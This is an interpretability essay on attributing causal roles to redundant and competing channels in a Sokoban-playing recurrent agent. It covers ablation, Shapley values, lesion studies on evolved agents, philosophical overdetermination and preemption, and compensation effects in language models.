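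Shapley values always sum to the joint effect of removing all the channels, which here is 3. Each channel's value is 1.5 under all three formulas in the table, but removing a single channel has an effect of 0, 3 or 1.5, depending on the formula. The Shapley values alone therefore don't show whether removing channel 1 would change the move.

The interaction between the two channels supplies the missing information:

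$$
I = v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing).
$$

It is −3 for max, where the channels overlap, +3 for min, where they depend on each other, and 0 for the sum.

### Several channels for each direction

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled three box-movement channels for up, six for down, five for left and six for right in the Sokoban agent. They argue that the duplicates separate short-term plans from long-term ones and also speed up planning. Because several layers have channels for the same direction, a plan can advance one square in each layer, and so several squares within one step. On a 20×20 level, the plans grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

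So the duplicate channels are probably not interchangeable. Removing one might slow a plan down rather than erase it, which would matter more on a level with long routes than on an easy one.

The overlap between channels also changes over time. According to the informal channel notes, the long-term down channel, L0H14, fades as other channels begin to represent the same pushes. The long-term up channel, L0H24, stays active after the short-term up channel has started. Both channels represent the same upward push for a while, so zeroing L0H24 during that time might not affect the move. Zeroing it ten steps earlier could delete the only long-term record of that push in a labelled box-movement channel.

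Nobody seems to have published a test that removes one box channel and leaves its duplicates in place. The cache ablation only weakly suggests overlap, since ablating a random 37 of the 59 path channels (63%) caused 72% as much damage as ablating all 59.

This training seems to produce duplicate channels regularly. Taufeeque and colleagues automatically labelled the channels in four more networks and found 21 to 28 box-movement channels in each, an average of more than five per direction. The counts are approximate because, on the main network, the automatic labels agreed only moderately with the hand-made ones for box and agent channels (an F1 score of 73.7%).

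A direct test would take only $8+64+32+64=168$ removals per situation, one for each subset of the channels within each direction. Six channels, for example, have 64 subsets. If the agent still pushed down with only one of the six down channels left, whichever one it was, but not with all six removed, that would be the max case.

### Channels that compete

Taufeeque and colleagues call the competition between short-term box channels for different directions a winner-takes-all mechanism. By the end of training, the channels strengthened themselves with an average weight of about 0.5 and suppressed each other with an average weight of about 0.2 in magnitude. This pattern was in place after about 19 million of the two billion training steps.

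On the level with two equally good routes, the intact network's down channel (L1H17) and right channel (L1H13) at first had similar values at the box's square. By the end of the second step, the down channel had prevailed, partly because it strengthened itself slightly more. When the researchers cut the kernels between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

This is good evidence that the suppression passes through those kernels, although it comes from one level built for the purpose. The researchers cut weights and left the channels in place, so the test doesn't show what the agent would do without one of the channels. But, like the link from L0H9 to L1H17, it suggests that removing a channel could change the move by ending the suppression of a rival.

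Suppose an agent has one channel for down, with value $D$, and one for right, with value $R$. Normally $D=1$ and $R=\max(0,\,0.9-D)$. The agent takes the direction with the higher value.

| Channel removed | $D$ | $R$ | $D-R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Down | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the down channel lowers $D-R$ by 1.9, of which 1.0 comes from losing the plan to go down and 0.9 from releasing the plan to go right. Removing the right channel as well reduces the drop to 1.0. The Shapley values are 1.45 for down and −0.45 for right, even though removing the right channel alone has no effect.

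The real network may be harder to disturb, because the other down channels might continue to suppress L1H13 if an experimenter removed L1H17. Long-term channels don't take part in the competition, so removing one shouldn't release another channel from suppression.

### Removing sets of neurons from evolved agents

The obvious remedy is to remove channels in combination and divide the total effect among them. Researchers developed methods for this more than twenty years ago, partly for studying brains, and tested them on small agents whose networks were evolved rather than trained by gradient descent.

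Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?* (2000), looked for a weight for each neuron that would predict the damage from any combination of removals. Let $m_i$ be 1 if neuron $i$ is intact and 0 if it isn't. They modelled performance, as a share of the intact network's, as

$$
\text{performance}\approx f\Big(\sum_i c_i m_i\Big),
$$

where $c_i$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ and $f$ is a curve that never falls. Their algorithm alternates between fitting $f$ with the contributions fixed and fitting the contributions with $f$ fixed.

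They first built a ten-neuron recurrent network designed to mislead simpler methods. Removing neurons one at a time missed the importance of neurons 4 to 6, because they could substitute for each other. Correlating activity with performance gave a high score to neuron 9, which had no influence. The new method, fitted to 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of removed and intact neurons, identified the importance of every neuron. Its predictions for 230 test combinations correlated at 0.998 with the actual results.

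They then applied it to three evolved agents that used fully recurrent networks to navigate and forage for food. Each network had a command neuron that switched the agent between very different modes of behaviour, and this neuron received a high contribution in all three. The motor neurons received almost none in an agent with a position sensor, but substantial contributions in the two agents whose memory relied on feedback from those neurons. Across 100 test combinations per agent, the correlations between predicted and actual performance were at least 0.992.

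In the max and min examples, the two channels would again get equal contributions, but the curve $f$ would distinguish the examples by rising early for max and late for min. But a single curve can't describe every network. A network might have one pair of redundant channels and another pair that works only together. While all four channels are intact, removing a cooperating channel does harm and removing a redundant one doesn't, so the cooperating channels must have larger contributions. Once one channel from each pair is missing, the remaining redundant channel must have the larger contribution, and no fixed contributions can satisfy both conditions. The Sokoban agent has duplicate channels and multiplying gates, so it may well contain both kinds of pair.

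*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003), a fuller study of evolved agents, found that this approach predicted the effects of multiple removals significantly better than single removals did. The study also applied the approach to individual connections, and concluded that the results cast doubt on the single-lesion method traditional in neuroscience.

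In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004), Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues replaced the fitted contributions with Shapley values and called the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. They demonstrated it on a model of how lampreys swim and on experiments that temporarily cooled parts of cats' brains. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) applied the method to evolved agents, analysing foraging networks with up to 100 elements.

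Shapley values require the result of every combination of removals, and in animals most of those experiments haven't been done. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005), Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues filled the gaps with a statistical model. For eight pairs of sensory neurons in a worm, they had results for 31 of the 256 combinations and predicted the rest. The model explained 65% to 80% of the variation in results they had held back from it. Any one prediction could still be far off, but Kaufman and colleagues point out that errors tend to cancel when the Shapley value averages over many predictions, provided the model isn't biased.

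### The connection that kept an agent from freezing

The clearest demonstration in a game-playing agent comes from Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. It received 12 numbers summarising two frames and had six output neurons, one for each action. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people, so it had learned something but played poorly.

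Fakhar and Hilgetag removed every neuron and every connection one at a time, with 512 samples for each. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. In the single removals, cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, yet removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections did no harm.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". One of the inputs, neuron −4, excites it, and its connection to itself holds it down. The results of cutting these two connections were:

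| Connection cut | Result |
|---|---|
| Neuron 0 to itself | Neuron 0 takes over and the agent mostly does nothing |
| Neuron −4 to neuron 0 | No particular change |
| Both | The agent plays normally again |

The Shapley analysis gave the self-connection a high positive value and the connection from neuron −4 a large negative one. The same pattern appears in the down-and-right example, where the second removal repairs damage from the first. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect and first observed it in cats.

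The Shapley analysis also ranked neuron 0 as the most important, which Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute to its self-connection. That explanation seems incomplete, because removing the whole neuron removes both the harmful input and the self-connection that restrains it. The neuron's high value must therefore depend on what happens when other neurons are also missing.

They also measured how much each single removal changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Removals that changed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the changes had no clear relation to the Shapley values. The two measures that agreed both came from single removals, which miss joint effects, so their agreement is not independent support for the single-removal ranking.

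### The cost for 96 channels

The Sokoban agent's 96 channels form 4,560 pairs, which an experimenter could easily test at a single step. But testing pairs would reveal only two-channel backups. Finding a backup as large as the six down channels without using the labels would require searching about 927 million sets of six. The 96 channels have $2^{96}$ subsets, or about $8\times10^{28}$.

Sampling makes Shapley values practical to compute on replays. Each random order requires about 95 new tests, so 1,000 orders would take 95,000 tests per step, or 5.7 million for a replay of 60 steps. That is about twice as many as Jucys and colleagues ran on their Minecraft agent, but on a much smaller network. In the max example, where a channel adds either 3 or 0, 1,000 orders would estimate its Shapley value of 1.5 with a standard error of about 0.05. Sampling is much less practical for live runs, where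 1,000 orders would take 47.5 million rollouts if each test played 500 levels.

*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* points out that when $v$ is the score for a whole game, the Shapley value doesn't show when a unit contributed. Using the log-odds of the move at one step as $v$ avoids this, but requires a new calculation for each step.

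A more serious problem is that most of the average comes from badly damaged networks. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every possible number of other intact channels, from 0 to 95. The case where all 95 others are intact matters most for explaining the agent's actual move, but it counts for only about 1% of the average. With 40 or 50 channels missing, the agent may hardly function, and its states will be far from those it reached in training. Even a precise estimate of the Shapley value could therefore be of little use for explaining the intact agent.

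Grouping the channels by label would reduce the number of combinations to test. If an experimenter treats the box channels for each direction as one unit, there are only four units and 16 combinations, and at least 76 of the 96 channels remain intact. However, the result then depends on the labels being right.

### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has more causes than it needs. In an example by Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither rock caused the bottle to shatter, which seems absurd.

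That definition is close to David Lewis's counterfactual account, in which an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and not without it. Lewis held that such dependence is enough for causation but not required. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that research on neural networks relies on this kind of dependence and so systematically misses redundant causes.

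Mueller argues that missing even a few of many causes could bias the results, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The Sokoban agent, for example, has six box channels for down and only three for up, so a ranking based on single removals could make the up channels look more important just because fewer others can replace them.

Mueller recommends setting channels as well as removing them. Using both tests identifies the relevant channels in both example networks, which neither test would do alone. In the max case, removing either channel alone has no effect, but setting either one to 1 when both start at zero makes the agent go left. In the min case, setting just one channel from the same start has no effect, but removing either one changes the move.

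It also helps to find the smallest sets of channels whose removal changes the move. In the min case, each channel is such a set by itself. In the max case, the only such set is the pair, so an experimenter can report that the agent needed at least one of the two channels, which is true and more informative than reporting that it needed neither.

It is less clear how often this problem arises. Mueller acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components produce the same effect, each usually adds a measurable amount, as in the last column of the first table. An experimenter who measures log-odds is therefore unlikely to miss the components' effects completely. This is much more likely to happen if the experimenter counts changed moves or discards every channel whose effect falls below some threshold.

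### Backups that wait

Suppose instead that Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, so Billy's rock hits nothing. Philosophers call this preemption. Suzy's rock is clearly the cause, although Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers hadn't.

A network can do the same if one channel suppresses its backup. Take the max formula again, but let $h_2$ stay at 0 while $h_1$ is active and rise to 1 when $h_1$ disappears:

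| Change | Log-odds of left, both channels active | Log-odds of left, backup waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| $h_1$ removed | 2 | 2 |
| $h_2$ removed | 2 | 2 |
| Both removed | −1 | −1 |
| $h_1$ removed, $h_2$ held at its original value | 2 | −1 |

Ordinary removals, in any combination, can't tell these two networks apart. Holding the backup, $h_2$, at its original value while removing the active channel can, because it prevents $h_2$ from taking over. Mueller writes that in a case of preemption, single removals would find the active cause but not the backup. That is right when the backup makes up for only part of the loss. When it makes up for all of it, as here, removing the active channel doesn't change the output either, so the experimenter also has to record what the other channels do after the removal.

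The competition between routes in Sokoban resembles preemption. If the down-then-right route wins and the experimenter deletes it, the network may switch to right-then-down and still deliver the box. In that case, the deleted plan was necessary for the push the agent made but not for solving the level. Lewis's later work allows for this by counting something as a cause if it influences how or when an event happens, not only whether it does.

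Compensation also makes it risky to chain separate findings together. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Similarly, even if experiments showed that L1H17 affects L1H18, that L1H18 affects the next-action channels, and that those affect the move, removing L1H17 might not change the move. Mueller considers such inferences safer when all the information has to pass through a single bottleneck, which he thinks is unlikely at the level of individual neurons.

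For LSTMs, he mentions tracing what each component writes to the memory and erases from it, as an alternative to counterfactuals. If two channels both wrote a left push to the same cell, both would get credit, even if either alone would have been enough. This would avoid the problem of the two rocks, but the experimenter would still have to show that the network used what the channels wrote.

### Compensation in language models

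Much of the evidence that networks compensate for removals comes from language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, and found that another layer compensated. This happened within a single pass through the network, without retraining.

McGrath and colleagues found this backup effect even in models trained without dropout, which would have been a natural explanation for it. An experimenter therefore can't rule out backups in an agent just because its training never removed any components.

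They also found that some late layers normally lower the score of the most likely next word. This could produce compensation without any dedicated backup. If a removal in an earlier layer reduces that word's score, and the late layers then lower it by less than usual, the final score will fall by less than the removal alone would cause. Later studies include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

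The Sokoban agent runs three ticks per step, which gives its other channels more opportunity to compensate for a removed channel than a single pass would. An experimenter could test whether they do by zeroing a top-layer channel only at the last tick, when other channels can't respond in time, and comparing the result with zeroing it at all three. We would normally expect the longer removal to change the move at least as often. If it changed the move less often, that would suggest that other channels had taken over, and recording their values at the second and third ticks would show which ones.
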